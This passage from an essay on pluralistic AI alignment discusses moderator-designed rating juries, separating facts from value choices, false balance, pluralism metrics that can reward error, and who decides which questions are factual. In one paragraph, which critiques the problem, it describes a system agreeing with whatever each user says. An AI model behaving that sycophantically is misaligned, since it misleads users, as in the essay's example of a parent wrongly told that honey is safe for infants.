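The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging whether comments were toxic, and could analyse 16 of the designs. The share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original pool of raters. The juries changed 13.6% of the decisions made by a standard system, mostly on comments that divided raters more than average. When the moderators explained why some groups should have more say, seven mentioned relevant experience or knowledge, and six mentioned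 marginalisation or past harm. Under the first reason, a group counts as an informed minority. The second is closer to a claim of fairness, and would apply even if the group knew nothing that others didn't.

A jury can keep an informed minority from being outvoted if the developer knows who is informed. For the honey question, the developer might give most of the seats to paediatric nurses, but the same nurses would be a poor choice to decide the tone of every biopsy answer. Background is only a rough guide to knowledge. Fazelpour and Fleisher point out that people don't acquire expertise about a form of oppression just by belonging to the group that suffers it, and suggest working with community leaders and advocacy organisations. Gordon and colleagues warn that a developer who selects racist jurors will get a racist model.

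### Stating the facts and leaving the choice open

Some disputes don't have to be settled, because the answer can separate the facts from the choice. An answer about stopping a medicine could give the share of people who are harmed (about 2%), describe the harm and the benefits, and note that people disagree about whether the risk is worth taking. For the biopsy question, the system could ask how directly the patient wants to hear the result.

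Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that a system can represent many views across all its conversations and still agree with whatever each user says. They want the system to acknowledge the limits of any view it gives, point out conflicts between values, and change its position only for good reasons. On the honey question, a parent who insists that honey is natural has not given a good reason. Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that somebody must decide which reasons count as good.

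This approach can also create a false balance. For example, "Some parents give honey before the age of one and others wait" is true but dangerous as advice. Fazelpour and Fleisher endorse a balanced presentation when competing views are equally justified, but a proportional one when there is a justified consensus, because balance would then amplify outlying views. The choice therefore depends on the quality of the evidence, which can't be determined by counting the raters on each side.

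### Pluralism and expertise

The case for pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI systems reflect a range of values, is strongest where no answer is correct. If 30 of 100 people prefer gentle answers, a system that is always blunt fails them for no good reason. Xu and colleagues add that recorded disagreement can be useful even when a system must give one answer. They compare this to a court that issues a single ruling and publishes the dissenting opinions, which later judges can consult. Such a record would preserve an informed minority's warning about honey until somebody checked it.

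The best reply is that measures of pluralism can reward error. One that Xu and colleagues suggest compares the distribution of a model's answers with the distribution of people's answers. On the honey question, a model would have to tell 70% of parents that honey is safe to get a perfect score. Another measures how much worse off a minority is than it would be with a model suited to its preferences. If most raters knew about botulism and a minority didn't, the correct answer would count as a loss to that minority. A pluralist can respond by limiting these measures to questions of value, but then has to say which questions those are.

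Deferring to expertise avoids this problem when the experts have good evidence. A parent who asks about honey wants to know whether it could hurt the baby, and medical knowledge answers that better than a survey of other parents' opinions. But experts can share blind spots, and the people affected may know things that experts don't. Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that people who have confronted a form of oppression together may recognise harmful language that others miss. Deference also doesn't help once experts have answered the factual question and people disagree only about how much risk is acceptable.

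### Who decides that a question is factual?

At present, developers largely decide this, often while cleaning their data. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) separates annotation errors, which it filters out, from legitimate disagreement, which its reward model represents. In its example of legitimate disagreement, two raters agree that one answer is better but differ over whether the other is "normal" or "bad". Under that definition, a rater who prefers the other answer falls outside the disagreement the model is meant to preserve.

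Voting on the classification would not make it neutral. As described earlier, people seem to regard an ethical view as more objective when they think others share it, so a majority might classify its own values as facts. Experts could do the same with the customs of their profession. Muhumuza and colleagues suspect that averaging in reward models already makes value-laden judgments look like facts, though they call this a hypothesis that still needs testing.

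A more workable safeguard is to let people challenge each classification. Whoever calls a question factual should have to name the evidence that would settle it. For honey, that could include records of infant botulism and tests for spores. Nobody could name such evidence for "A 2% risk is too high", so that part of the question should stay open. Gordon and colleagues propose that organisations publish the make-up of their juries and let the people affected contest it, much as lawyers in US courts can object to the improper removal of a juror. Developers could do the same with their lists of factual questions.

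Somebody would still have to rule on the objections. Gordon and colleagues also warn that a platform could use a jury to avoid blame for its decisions, and insist that the organisation remains responsible. A developer who hands classification to an outside panel likewise remains responsible, since the developer still picks the panel and decides which disputes it hears.
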